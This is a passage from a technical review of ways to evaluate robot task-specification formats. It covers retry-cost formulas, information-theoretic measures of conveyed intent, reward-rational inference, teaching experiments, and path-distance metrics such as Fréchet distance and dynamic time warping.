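"Attempts" here means the number of times people changed or restarted a sketch before confirming it, so it doesn't include the robot's failures. People with little technical experience took 37% longer than the control group. A gap that size could determine which of two formats appears faster if the researchers tested one on students and the other on pensioners.

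At two tasks per person, the elderly group failed 2 of 20 tasks (90.0% completion) and the group with little technical experience failed 2 of 14 (85.7%). The control group's 96.4% isn't possible with 14 attempts, but it matches 27 successes in 28, so perhaps that group did each task twice.

Since everyone used sketches, these times can't show that sketching is faster than other methods. The paper's introduction claims that 92% of elderly participants specified a cleaning task within three attempts, against 48% with a tablet interface. But the user study reports no results for a tablet interface, and 92% isn't a possible share of ten people. The figures may come from a different test, but they aren't usable evidence without the details.

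### Counting retries and reuse

A quick format that often fails can cost more time than a slow one that works. The cost also depends on whether the user has to write or draw a new specification every time. Suppose $S$ is the time to produce a specification, $R$ is the time of one rollout and $p$ is the chance that a rollout succeeds. If each rollout succeeds or fails independently, the robot needs $1/p$ attempts per success on average. The expected time for $n$ successful uses of one specification is

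$$T(n) = S + n\,\frac{R}{p}$$

Suppose a quick format takes 20 seconds to specify and succeeds 50% of the time, while a slow format takes 90 seconds and succeeds 75% of the time. Each rollout takes 60 seconds.

| Successful uses | Quick format | Slow format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 s | 170 s |
| 2 | 260 s | 250 s |
| 3 | 380 s | 330 s |
| 5 | 620 s | 490 s |

The slow format takes 70 seconds longer at the start but saves 40 seconds per use, so it saves time overall from the second use onwards. If its user also needed a 26-minute tutorial like Tabula's, and the quick format needed none, it would save time overall only from the 41st use.

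Failures often leave a mess as well. On average, the quick format fails once for every success and the slow one fails once for every three, so if the user needs 45 seconds to put things back after each failure, the two formats tie on the first use. But someone who can leave the room while the robot works may not mind the extra rollouts. Studies should therefore report the user's time and the robot's time separately.

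The formula assumes that retrying the same specification might work. This is reasonable when the gripper slips, but not when the policy has misread the sentence, because it will probably misread it again. Suppose that every failure is of this second kind, so that half of the quick specifications always work and half never do. The user then writes new ones until one works, which takes two tries and $(20 + 60)/0.5 = 160$ seconds on average. The slow format takes $(90 + 60)/0.75 = 200$ seconds. After that, both need 60 seconds per use, so the slow format's total time stays 40 seconds longer on average.

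The two calculations use the same success rates but lead to opposite conclusions. Researchers can find out which calculation applies by rerunning each failed specification several times without changing it. If a specification fails every time, the problem is probably its wording or how the policy interprets it, whereas failing half the time suggests a problem with execution.

Reuse also depends on the format. "Put the mug beside the kettle" still works after the mug has moved to the other end of the counter, but a trajectory sketch drawn before the move starts in the wrong place. If the slow format in the example is a sketch that the user has to redraw each time, every use takes $90 + 80 = 170$ seconds. A sentence takes 20 seconds once and 120 seconds per use, so it takes less total time however often the user needs the task done.

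## Measuring how many intentions a format can tell apart

When a scene allows only one sensible task, as Guo and colleagues pointed out, a policy can succeed while barely using the user's message. A direct test of conveyed intent therefore needs a scene with several valid goals, and a check on which one the robot pursues:

1. Arrange a scene in which the robot could reasonably pursue any of several goals.
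2. Pick a goal at random and have a person specify it.
3. Run the policy, and have an observer who doesn't know the goal record which one the robot went for.
4. Reset the scene and repeat until every goal has come up many times.

The random choice matters because policies often favour one goal. A policy that usually heads for the pot would score well if the pot were the goal in most trials.

### Bread, a pot and a toaster

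Zou and colleagues built a scene of this kind to test RoboPrompt. A robot arm picks up bread from a bowl and puts it in a pot or in the left or right slot of a toaster. The researchers trained three policies on 46 demonstrations per target, using the same sentence throughout, so the text did not indicate which target the user wanted. Without steering, the policies differed in how often they chose each target. A person then steered them towards one target at a time.

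| Policy | Interventions followed | Progress, unsteered | Progress, steered (left slot / right slot / pot) | Interventions per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.44% | 59.6% | 77.5% / 72.4% / 89.8% | 2.35 to 2.95 |
| Diffusion Policy | 97.1% | 46.5% | 71.3% / 64.75% / 57.95% | 3.45 to 4.80 |
| FastWAM | 100% | 46.2% | 57.4% / 62.3% / 52.3% | 2.65 to 3.15 |

The researchers call the first measure prompt alignment. FastWAM followed every intervention but still completed only 52% to 62% of the task on average, so misreading directions can't explain its failures.

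Alignment and progress differ mainly because alignment measures one movement and progress measures the whole task. Suppose a user taps a point above the left slot and the gripper goes there, but the bread catches on the rim. The robot has followed the intervention, but the bread is not in the toaster. Zou and colleagues also ignored any dimension the input left out, so a gripper that moves left at the wrong height still counts as following "left". Diffusion Policy's occasional misses are too rare to explain its results. At 97.1% per intervention and 4.4 interventions per rollout, it would follow all of them in about 88% of rollouts if the misses were independent, but its average progress towards the pot was 58%.

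High alignment is also partly a product of the system's design, because the policy has little influence just after an intervention.

Neither number measures how often the robot pursued the target the user had in mind. The results table gives progress for each target but doesn't count the rollouts that ended at a different one. People also intervened several times per rollout, so a single trace or direction may not have been enough to identify the target. The unsteered policies have one progress figure for all three targets, presumably because reaching any target counted. If so, their task was easier, and the table understates how much steering helped.

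Six first-time users also tried the system after a five-minute introduction and made about as much progress as experienced users. But the policy they steered had learned only to fill the right-hand slot, so the test included no competing goals to tell apart.

### Counting what a message conveys

Information theory has a unit for this, the bit. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If $W$ is what the user wants and $p(w)$ is the probability of each possible wish, the uncertainty before any message is

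$$H(W) = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

The information a format conveys is the average fall in that uncertainty once somebody has read the specification $S$:

$$I(W;S) = H(W) - H(W \mid S)$$

With the pot and the two slots equally likely, the uncertainty is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. A user who names the exact target removes all of it. Suppose instead that users name only the appliance. After "put it in the pot", nothing remains uncertain. After "put it in the toaster", one bit remains, because it could be either slot. Two-thirds of users want a slot, so on average $\tfrac{2}{3}$ of a bit remains, and naming the appliance conveys $1.58 - 0.67 = 0.92$ bits. (The toaster sentence by itself conveys only 0.58, and the average is higher because the pot sentence conveys 1.58.)

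The same formula applies to the robot's behaviour, with the target the robot went for in place of $S$. The four robots below are hypothetical, and each receives requests for the three targets equally often.

| What the robot does | Right target | Information about the wish |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the requested target | 100% | 1.58 bits |
| Goes to the requested target 80% of the time, otherwise to one of the other two at random | 80% | 0.66 bits |
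| Gets the appliance right, but picks a slot at random | 67% | 0.92 bits |
| Always goes to the pot | 33% | 0 bits |

The robot with the random slots is right less often than the one with random errors, but its behaviour reveals more about the request because it never confuses the pot with the toaster. The 80% robot is still the better choice for someone who just wants toast in the right place. A study should report both the success rate and the bits, since a decent success rate with few bits suggests that the policy is guessing well. Estimating the bits also requires a reasonable sample, because with 60 rollouts even a robot that chose targets at random would appear to convey about 0.05 bits.

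If the scene is the same each time, a robot's behaviour can't contain more information about the user's wish than the message did. So if a robot scores 0.92 bits, the message conveyed at least that much. A score of zero doesn't mean the message was uninformative, because the policy may have ignored it.

The number of bits depends on which wishes the experimenters list. If users also care whether the crust faces up or down, there are six wishes and 2.58 bits to convey, and "put it in the left slot" falls one bit short. If they don't care, the crust should stay off the list, and showing it facing up in a photograph doesn't change the photograph's score. The robot might still waste time turning the bread over, so this measure detects under-specification but misses over-specification. The starting probabilities also matter. In a household that wants the left slot 80% of the time and each other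 target 10%, there are only 0.92 bits to convey, however clear the message.

### What a flat drawing loses

Mehta and colleagues, whose L2D2 users taught a robot by drawing paths, measured information differently. They didn't list wishes. They asked how much of the robot's position disappears when someone draws it on a flat picture. If $x$ and $y$ run across the camera image and $z$ runs away from the camera, the loss is

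$$I_{\text{loss}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(y) + \mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

where the variances describe how widely the gripper's possible positions spread in each direction. Suppose the gripper works in a box 80 cm wide, 60 cm deep and 30 cm high, and every position in the box is equally likely. The variance in each direction is then proportional to the square of the box's length, so a camera looking level from the front loses

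$$\frac{60^2}{80^2 + 60^2 + 30^2} \approx 33\%$$

A camera looking straight down loses only the height, about 8%, and one tilted halfway between the two loses about 21%. L2D2 positions the camera so that it points along the direction in which the gripper moves least. Mehta and colleagues point out that a depth camera wouldn't help, because the user would still be drawing in two dimensions.

The formula is useful for placing a camera, but it weights every position in the workspace equally, whatever the user cares about, so 8% is not the share of the user's intent that the drawing loses. Someone who wants the mug carried 25 cm above the laptop and someone who doesn't mind it skimming the keys would draw the same line on an overhead picture, so the drawing conveys zero bits about that difference. For someone who only wants a bowl pushed across the table, the missing height doesn't matter.

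The drawing also covers only the gripper's position, since L2D2 users mark its turning, opening and closing separately. It doesn't show any objects moving, and without help the robot would continue to the basket after failing to pick up the cube.

Mehta and colleagues argue that the network that turns drawings back into three-dimensional motions can reduce the loss below the formula's value. It does this by learning which depth is typical at each point of the image. The typical depth is a sensible guess about the workspace, but it adds no evidence about an unusual height that this user wanted.

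### Treating every input as evidence about a wish

The bread calculation assumed that users who want a slot always say "toaster". For real users, someone has to estimate how likely each kind of person is to produce each message. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a model that does this for sentences, demonstrations, corrections and switching the robot off.

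In their model, the user's wish is a reward function $r$, which gives a score to every way the robot could move. Any input is a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, and people choose options with better results more often:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

The function $\psi$ translates each option into robot motions. A demonstration translates into itself. A sentence translates into all the motions that fit it, with equal weight, and its score is the average of their scores. A larger $\beta$ means the person chooses the best option more reliably. Bayes' rule then turns the choice into a belief about the person's wish.

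The mug and the laptop make a small example. Suppose everybody loses 1 point if the robot takes the long way around the laptop. Careful users lose 2 points if it goes over the laptop, and the others lose nothing. At the start, the robot thinks a user is equally likely to be of either kind. With $\beta = 1$, the model gives these beliefs:

| The user's input | Options the model considers | Belief that the user is careful |
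|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the long way around | Around the laptop; over it | 73% |
| "Keep it away from the laptop" | That sentence; "put the mug beside the kettle" | 62% |
| "Keep it away from the laptop" | Those two; "take it over the laptop" | 73% |

A person who heard the sentence would be far more confident than 62%, because hardly anyone mentions a laptop they don't care about. The model treats the sentence as weaker evidence because it scores it only by the motions it allows. Adding a third sentence, which the user never said, to the list of options raises the belief to 73%. With $\beta = 5$, the three beliefs rise to 99%, 92% and 99%, so the ranking of language and demonstration in this example depends on a made-up list of sentences. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that for most inputs nobody observes the set of options, and that a wrong guess about it can lead to a wrong conclusion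 about what the user wants.

A robot that takes "Do not go into the water" literally could obey by standing still. If it considers what else the person could have said, it can work out that someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

The model combines several inputs by multiplying their probabilities. In the example, the detour and the sentence in the last row together raise the belief to 88%. This assumes that the two inputs are independent given the wish, but people often don't mention what they have just shown.

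A robot can use the same model to choose which kind of input to ask for, by estimating which would reduce its uncertainty most. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best early on and comparisons, where the person picks the better of two motions, were best later. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that collecting demonstrations first and then asking the questions expected to be most informative yields at least as much information as the reverse order. Both this proof and Jeon and colleagues' experiments assume that people choose according to a formula of this kind.

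All of this fails if the robot's list of possible concerns is missing the one that matters. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports a test with 500 simulated users, who each gave one demonstration and then answered ten preference questions. When a standard method knew about only two of the three things the users cared about, its performance got worse as they answered more questions, because it treated every answer as evidence about those two. A robot with no concept of laptops would similarly misinterpret a detour around one, perhaps as a preference for the left side of the counter.

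### When showing beats telling

Experiments in which people teach other people do not need a robot policy or a formula for how users choose. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) paired strangers online for an object-collecting game. The learner had eight seconds per round to steer a character to coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The teacher knew the values and could explain them by chat or replay the round as a demonstration. Half the teachers also saw the learner's colours and shapes.

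| What the teacher saw | Learner's score, taught by chat | Learner's score, taught by demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Values, colours and shapes | 100 | 98 |
| Values only | 59 | 105 |

Learners with no teacher also scored 59, and players who could see the values themselves scored 168. So chat didn't help when the teacher couldn't see the features that determined the values, whereas demonstration worked equally well either way. Without colours to refer to, chat teachers sent messages like "top left corner is the best", which are no help once the objects have moved.

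Robot users can be in the same position. Someone giving instructions by phone from another room doesn't know what the robot's camera can see. But a person standing in the kitchen with the same view as the robot has little reason to expect a demonstration to work better than a sentence.

In a follow-up with the same title, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) varied the complexity of the rule being taught. Objects differed in colour, shape and fill, and each was worth 1 or −1. A simple rule might be that blue is good, and an intermediate one that filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good. The hardest rules depended on all three features. After ten rounds, learners gave the value of all eight kinds of object. Across 208 pairs, learners taught through language learned the rules more accurately than those who watched demonstrations, and the gap grew with the complexity of the rule. The latter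 tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. A second experiment with 284 pairs again hid the features from some teachers, which badly impaired teaching by chat but not by demonstration.

The number of alternatives doesn't explain why complicated rules are harder. There are six simple rules (three features, with either value good) and six intermediate ones (three pairs of features, with two possible rules for each pair), so picking one out takes $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits in both cases. Complicated rules are probably harder because learners expect simple ones, so when a demonstration fits both, they believe the simple one. A user who demonstrates "wash the mugs that are dirty, unless they belong to a guest" would probably run into the same problem.

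Most demonstration teachers in these games made no special effort to teach. In the second 2023 experiment, 75% of their demonstrations simply achieved the best possible score. But people can change how they act in order to teach. *Showing versus Doing*, a 2016 study, compared people who crossed coloured tiles to complete a task with people who did so to show someone else how. Those showing the task visited a greater variety of tiles and went back over their steps 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 times for those just doing it. The eight-second limit may have left teachers in the collecting game no time for this. A study of demonstrations should record whether people were asked to do the task or to teach it, because their demonstrations will differ.

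Neural networks show a similar pattern. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) trained them to teach each other in a comparable game. Demonstration worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones. The networks invented their own language, though, so the result is weak evidence about English.

### Changing the scene after the demonstration

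Some intentions can be told apart only when the scene changes. For example, if a user demonstrates placing a mug near a kettle, the intention could be to put the mug beside the kettle or at that spot on the counter. The two intentions lead to different motions only after someone moves the kettle.

Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) built a systematic test of this in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*. A simulated robot pushes coloured blocks around a flat workspace. All demonstrations of a task start from one fixed scene, and the test scenes change one aspect at a time: small shifts of position, an entirely new layout, or different colours, shapes, numbers of blocks or friction. A final version changes every aspect that applies to the task at once. Each rollout gets a score from 0, for doing nothing, to 1, for matching a perfect demonstrator.

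The pattern of failures shows what the policy learned from the demonstration. If someone demonstrates pushing a red square into a corner and the policy fails only when the square is yellow, it learned that redness mattered. In a task such as sorting blocks by colour, a policy that ignored colour would fail. The existing methods that Toyer and colleagues tested relied heavily on details of the original scene. Standard remedies, such as randomly altering colours and positions in the training images, helped with small visual changes but not with scenes that required the robot to behave very differently.

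This is easier in the benchmark than in a home, because the benchmark's designers chose starting scenes that rule out obvious misreadings, such as thinking that colour matters when it doesn't. Real users don't arrange their belongings to prevent such misreadings.

Two 2026 studies described earlier, RoboFollow and *Encoded but Not in Control*, test for the same kind of failure in recent policies that follow sentences. *Encoded but Not in Control* keeps the scene fixed and changes the instruction, whereas MAGICAL keeps the goal fixed and changes the scene. A comparison of goal formats needs both tests. Changing the instruction shows whether it affects the robot at all, and changing the scene shows whether the robot understood the instruction or only memorised a motion.

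### A human reader as a baseline

When a robot goes to the wrong slot, either the message or the policy could be to blame. A human reader can separate the two. Toyer and colleagues came close to this idea by requiring that a person could work out the goal of each task from a few demonstrations. That was a rule for designing tasks. For comparing formats, it should be a measurement:

1. Collect specifications in each format from users whose wishes the researchers have recorded.
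2. Show each one to somebody who sees the same starting scene as the robot but doesn't know the wish.
3. Ask that person to pick which result the user wanted, or say that they can't tell.
4. Give the same specifications to the policy and record which goal it pursues.
5. Have a third group guess with no message at all, to find out how much the scene gives away.

Suppose readers choose the right goal for 95% of the sentences and 75% of the sketches, while the policy pursues the right goal for 50% of the sentences and 70% of the sketches. A test with the robot alone would rank sketches first. The readers' answers show that the sentences conveyed more of what users wanted and that the policy interprets them poorly. The robot's owner should use sketches for now, while its engineers work on the language training. If readers also failed on the sentences, better training would help little, and users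 would need a different format or help with wording.

Readers can infer from the options in a multiple-choice question which details matter. Someone who sees two photographs, one with the mug gripped by its handle and one by its rim, will search the message for a hint about grip. Asking readers to move the objects themselves, in the real scene or on a picture, avoids this problem for end states. Other intentions probably require a list of options, so the options should also differ in some details that users didn't care about.

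People aren't ideal readers either, because they bring common sense that no policy has and can misread a message that works well on a robot. Gu and colleagues learned to draw an extra peak above a high shelf because their policy placed objects better that way, but a human reader might take it as a request to lift the object and show it to somebody. If the robot outperforms human readers on a format, people have probably adapted their messages to the robot. The teaching games already include a human reader, since the learner is a person. Robot studies could easily add one, because no robot has to move.

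### Exact positions in words

Language can be precise about position when it includes numbers, as in "push it 7 cm forward and 3 cm left". Suppose the object could end up anywhere in a square with 20 cm sides, and it has to land within 1 cm of the target. The square has room for roughly $400 / \pi \approx 127$ distinguishable targets, so a sentence with exact numbers can convey about 7 bits. "Forward and left", which picks out a quarter of the square, conveys 2 bits.

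*Text-to-3D Policy* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) tested whether a policy can use such sentences. Each instruction came from a template with numbers for a target position, a distance or how far to open a door. The policy saw the scene as a cloud of 3D points with no marker at the target, and it got the numbers only from the instruction. Each task had 20 targets for training, with one demonstration each, and 20 new ones for testing. The success criteria were strict. For example, a pushed object had to end up within 1 cm of the position given in the instruction.

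Across five tasks in the Meta-World simulator, the average success rates were:

| What the policy received | Success on new targets |
|---|---|
| No sentence | 16.2% |
| The sentence, through an ordinary language network | 19.1% |
| The sentence, after training that matched whole instructions to whole demonstrations | 36.1% |
| The sentence, after training that also matched single words to parts of the motion | 50.3% |
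| The same, with 40 training targets | 76.4% |

The last four rows use the same kind of sentence, with the same precision, so the whole difference between 19.1% and 76.4% comes from how the policy learned to read it. Someone who saw only the first two rows would have concluded that words can't specify a position. In a separate check, the policy succeeded 55.0% of the time with a visible target marker and no sentence, and 12.7% with a sentence and no marker. This gap is also poor evidence against language, because it may reflect how the policy learned to read sentences rather than what sentences can specify.

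On a real robot, Yang, Wu and colleagues raised success from 47.5% to 65.0% by adding the word-by-word training, or from 19 to 26 successes in 40 attempts. That difference is small enough to be chance, but they also saw gains in all 15 tasks they tried in simulation, across three simulators.

These numbers come from templates that software filled in using exact coordinates, not from users. A person in a kitchen has to estimate the coordinates and may not know where the robot measures from. If people's estimates were off by up to 5 cm, the square with 20 cm sides would have room for only about five distinguishable targets, or 2.3 bits, which is hardly more than "forward and left" conveys. To measure people's error without a robot, participants could look at two photographs of a counter and write down how far the mug should move, and someone else could then place it with a ruler.

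## Measuring whether the robot kept to the manner the user wanted

If a user asks a robot to hold a mug by the handle, the robot can carry it by the rim and still score a full success, because the success rate depends only on the end state.

In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, the path led to a drawer's handle, but the gripper failed to open the drawer there, so the robot pulled it open by its edge. This recovery helps a user who only wants the drawer open, but not one who has just painted the edge. Zou and colleagues warn that successful steered rollouts can also contain oscillations, repeated gripping and long detours. Policies they trained on 20 successful rollouts filtered for length and resemblance to expert demonstrations made better task progress on all three tasks than policies trained on 20 successful rollouts picked at random.

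### The distance between two paths

The obvious measure for a trajectory sketch is the distance between the path the user drew and the path the robot's hand took. Gu and colleagues used the discrete Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two paths get when both are followed in order, but only to compare rollouts with training motions. It would also work for sketches once software projects the hand's positions onto the camera image.

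Let the drawn path be the points $p_1, \dots, p_m$ and the executed path $q_1, \dots, q_n$, with $d(p_i, q_j)$ the straight-line distance between two of them. The walker follows the drawn path and the dog the executed one, and at each step either or both move to their next point. If $F(i,j)$ is the shortest leash that gets them as far as $p_i$ and $q_j$, then

$$F(i,j) = \max\Big\{ d(p_i, q_j),\ \min\{F(i-1,j),\ F(i,j-1),\ F(i-1,j-1)\} \Big\}$$

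The calculation starts from $F(1,1) = d(p_1, q_1)$ and skips any terms that fall outside the paths. The Fréchet distance is $F(m,n)$.

Suppose a laptop on a counter, seen from above, covers the area from $x = 15$ to $45$ cm and $y = -10$ to $15$ cm. The user draws a detour through (0, 0), (20, 25), (40, 25) and (60, 0). The robot's hand goes through (0, 0), (20, 13), (40, 13) and (60, 0), which cuts across the laptop's edge. The table gives $F$ in centimetres.

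| Drawn point | (0, 0) | (20, 13) | (40, 13) | (60, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 23.9 | 42.1 | 60 |
| (20, 25) | 32.0 | 12 | 23.3 | 47.2 |
| (40, 25) | 47.2 | 23.3 | 12 | 32.0 |
| (60, 0) | 60 | 42.1 | 23.9 | 12 |

The answer is 12 cm, in the bottom right cell. It can't be smaller, because the walker has to stand at (20, 25) at some point, and the dog never gets closer than 12 cm to that point.

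Another common measure, dynamic time warping, uses the same pairing rules but adds up the distances instead of taking the largest one. The next table gives the scores of three possible rollouts on both measures.

| Executed path | Middle points | Fréchet distance | Dynamic time warping | Path length | Crosses the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in | (20, 13), (40, 13) | 12 cm | 24 cm | 68 cm | Yes |
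| Swings wide | (20, 37), (40, 37) | 12 cm | 24 cm | 104 cm | No |
| Swerves once | (20, 25), (40, 45) | 20 cm | 20 cm | 110 cm | No |

The Fréchet distance gives the same score to the rollout that crosses the laptop and the one that swings wide, and a worse score to the one that swerves. Dynamic time warping scores the swerve best, but it also gives the first two rollouts the same score. Neither measure accounts for why the user drew a detour. The path that crosses the laptop is the shortest, so it would score best on efficiency.

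Gu and colleagues point out that their version of the Fréchet distance leaves out the hand's orientation and the opening and closing of the gripper. A robot that traced the drawn line perfectly but held the mug by its rim would therefore score zero, the best possible result. The Fréchet distance also ignores speed, because it allows each path to be traced at any pace.

### When the drawing isn't what the user wanted

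A path score measures how closely the robot follows the user's drawing, even where the drawing differs from what the user wanted. If someone with a tremor draws a line that wobbles by 3 cm, a robot that copies every wobble gets a perfect score, while a robot that smooths the line is scored as 3 cm off, though the user probably wanted the smooth motion. *Sketch-to-Skill* (2025), which turns drawings into three-dimensional robot paths, presents robustness to imperfect sketches as a strength, but a strict path score could count it as an error.

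Experts' drawings can also mislead. Gu and colleagues drew an extra peak above a high shelf only to help their policy, so a policy that placed the apple on the shelf without following that peak would have been worse only in its path score.

Their policy makes only a "best effort" to follow the line. If the can is 2 cm to the left of the line, the hand should go to the can. It would make sense to score the path in two parts, allowing corrections near where the gripper touches something and holding the robot to the drawn route in between. But the researchers would still have to ask the user, who might care about the approach to the can and not the route.

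Zhi, Zhang and Johnson-Roberson (2023), in *Instructing Robots by Sketching*, came closer to measuring what the user expected, because they tested against drawings that their system had never received:

1. A user looked at a simulated scene from three camera positions and drew three paths to a target on each view.
2. The system learned a set of three-dimensional paths from the drawings on two of the views.
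3. The researchers projected the average of the learned paths onto the third view.
4. They measured the Fréchet distance from that average to each of the user's drawings there, as a percentage of the image's width.

| Scene | Learned path | Straight line between the correct ends | Drawings copied from the nearest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 3.9% | 7.4% | 33.2% |
| Shelf | 5.3% | 9.7% | 7.9% |

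The straight line is a useful baseline because it has the right start and end but no information about the route. The learned paths roughly halved its error, so the drawings conveyed something about the manner. The table shows that even a path that ignores the manner can score under 10% on a simple reach, so a small distance means little without such a baseline. It would also help to know how much the user's three drawings differed from each other, since a robot shouldn't have to match them more closely than that.

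Averaging the learned paths creates another problem when a user passes a vase on the left in some drawings and on the right in others, because the average path may go straight through the vase. Zhi and colleagues also report a Wasserstein distance, which compares a set of five generated paths with the set of drawings and so doesn't depend on the average. Both measures apply to the generated paths, and a real arm could depart from them.

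### Scores from robots that follow marks and paths

In *Robotic Visual Instruction* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025), users draw arrows and circles on a picture of the scene. An arrow's tail marks where to grip an object, its shaft the route and its head the destination. Green marks the first step, blue the second and pink the third. The researchers argue that an arrow attached to the object is easier to draw than the complete path of the robot's hand.

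One of their eight real-world tasks required the robot to follow a particular path. Two systems that took instructions in words each failed all ten attempts, while two versions of the arrow system succeeded in six and seven of ten. This result measures the robot's manner better than an ordinary success rate does, because following the path was part of the task. But a success doesn't show how closely the robot followed the arrow, and the word-based systems also differed from the arrow system in how they found objects and planned motions.

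Li and colleagues also rated "spatiotemporal alignment" on a six-point scale, and the arrow system did best. The rating covers both the consistency of the motion and the object's final position, so a middling score could result from either a wrong route or a wrong final position. Separate ratings would have distinguished these errors.

They also compared formats by plotting six successful paths for each, sampled from 50 trials. Goal images did well on the end state but poorly on the path, while arrows produced tightly bunched paths. Bunching shows that the robot is consistent, but all the paths could still be 10 cm from the arrow.

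*MolmoAct* tested steering with a clean bowl and a dirty bowl. After an ambiguous instruction such as "pick up the bowl", the policy planned a path to one of them, and a user then redirected it to the other. A drawn path worked 75% of the time, 33 points more often than instructions that participants phrased themselves. The score measured progress on the task, so it depended on which bowl the robot went for and how far it got, not on whether the hand followed the drawn path. The policy's training paths had at most five points, so a narrow detour between two of those points could be missing from the specification.

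It is worth scoring how closely a robot follows the user separately from whether it succeeds, but the two goals can conflict. In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) let people steer a trained policy by marking a point, drawing a sketch or physically correcting the robot, and defined a distance from the user's input for each. Across six steering methods, those that followed the input more closely tended to violate more constraints and fail more tasks. Researchers who reported only the distance could therefore recommend a method that follows the user's input but fails the task.

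If the robot does leave the line, the cause could be the policy's reading of it or the arm's execution. *Dream.exe* (2026) measures execution separately. It extracts robot paths from AI-generated videos, has a simulated robot carry them out, and compares the commanded and executed paths using normalised dynamic time warping. It also reports position and rotation errors and, separately, whether the task succeeded. The robots reached between 40% and 75% of the intermediate checkpoints, depending on the video model. So even if a path is read perfectly, the arm may be unable to follow it. For a drawn path, researchers could log both the commanded motion and the arm's actual motion, and compare each with the drawing.

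Path distances can also be used in training. AnyUser, the cleaning robot from Yang and colleagues, learns partly from a dynamic time warping score that compares the sketched route with a simulated run. This encourages the robot to follow the sketch, including any mistakes in it.

### Order, grip and speed

Scoring the order of steps by exact match with a list is too strict. Suppose a user wants the robot to rinse a bowl, dry it, put it in the cupboard and wipe the sink, but doesn't care when it wipes the sink. A robot that wipes the sink first and then does the rest in order scores 0 out of 4, because no step is in its listed position. A robot that rinses the bowl, puts it away wet, dries it afterwards and then wipes the sink scores 2 out of 4. Counting only the pairs of steps whose order matters corrects the ranking, with 3 out of 3 for the first robot and 2 out of 3 for the second. Two-thirds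 still seems too high for a robot that put the bowl away wet.

Researchers have to judge the order of steps from the robot's actions, because a model's written plan can be a poor guide. Li and colleagues asked people to check the written task descriptions and plans that language models produced from the drawings. The model they had trained on such drawings got 38% right in the real-world tasks, but the robot it controlled succeeded 87.5% of the time. On the path-following task, its written answers were never right, but the robot succeeded in seven of ten attempts.

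Zou and colleagues' filter for rollouts has a related weakness. It pairs moments in the rollout with similar-looking moments in an expert demonstration and adds a penalty if the rollout is longer than usual. The paired moments don't have to come in the same order, so the filter could miss two steps done in the wrong order if each looks right by itself.

The simplest score for grip is the distance between the marked point and the point where the gripper closed. But if the user marks a mug's handle, a grip 1 cm from the mark might be on the rim, while one 3 cm away is still on the handle. When the user cares about the part, recording which part the gripper held is more informative. Li and colleagues' system picks the feasible grasp closest to the arrow's tail, which may be on the rim if the software finds none on the handle. Their software located points in the drawings with average errors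 of 7 to 19 pixels across four tasks. These errors show how accurately the system reads the drawing, but a study would still have to check where the gripper closed.

Speed is harder to compare with a drawing, because most drawings don't include it. Gu and colleagues' sketches use colour to show the fraction of the total time that has passed at each point. This can show that the hand should slow down near the shelf, but not whether the whole job should take ten seconds or a minute.

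*Is Success All You Need?* (2026) scores the robot's motion on duration, path length, total gripper movement and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes and a common measure of smoothness. It times each rollout by the simulator's clock to exclude the computer's computing time. That is sensible for comparing motions, but a person waiting for the robot to bring a mug also has to wait for the computing.

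These scores also have built-in preferences that the user may not share. Jerk is the third derivative of position, so if a robot follows the same path in twice the time, its jerk falls by a factor of $2^3 = 8$, and a very slow robot will score as very smooth. Short durations and short paths suit a user in a hurry, but not one who said "slowly" or "go around". The scores are useful for describing how two formats differ, but they measure intent only if the user has stated whether they should be high or low.

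### Asking for the user's verdict

The user can judge things that no formula includes, such as whether a motion near their face felt too fast. But people who see the robot succeed may judge its motion more generously. A study could reduce this effect by showing the user a clip that stops before the mug reaches the counter, asking about the motion, and then showing the ending and asking about the result.

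The choice of judge also matters. In another *MolmoAct* test, ten participants wrote 29 instructions for simulated robots, and 100 annotators picked the rollout that best matched each one. The annotators preferred MolmoAct to a rival policy called SpatialVLA in 58% of comparisons. Annotators can see that a can landed in the wrong bowl, but they can't know that the instruction's writer wanted it kept upright on the way.

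Automatic judges seem especially unreliable for paths. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested vision-language models on following a single coloured wire in a simple picture, with no crossings or overlaps. Even the strongest model failed on nearly a quarter of the wires. Measuring the path with the robot's position sensors is more reliable and probably cheaper.

### What a demonstration includes by accident

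A demonstration shows how to do a task, including the path, grip, order and speed, but it also includes incidental details such as the demonstrator's hesitations, the side of the counter they happened to stand on and the hand they prefer. A score for resemblance to the demonstration rewards the robot for copying these details too.

Repeated demonstrations help, because people tend to vary what they don't care about. Suppose a user carries a mug past a laptop three times. At the halfway point, the mug is 24, 25 and 26 cm above the counter, and 10, 20 and 30 cm to the side of the laptop. The averages are 25 and 20 cm, with standard deviations of 1 and 10 cm. If the robot carries the mug at a height of 22 cm and 13 cm to the side, it is 3 cm too low and 7 cm too close. Dividing each deviation by the user's own variation gives

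$$\frac{|22 - 25|}{1} = 3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|13 - 20|}{10} = 0.7$$

The height error is smaller in centimetres but more serious by this measure, because the user kept the height consistent and let the distance vary. Zhi and colleagues' model already estimates how much a user's drawings vary at each moment, so its estimates could be used to calculate such a score.

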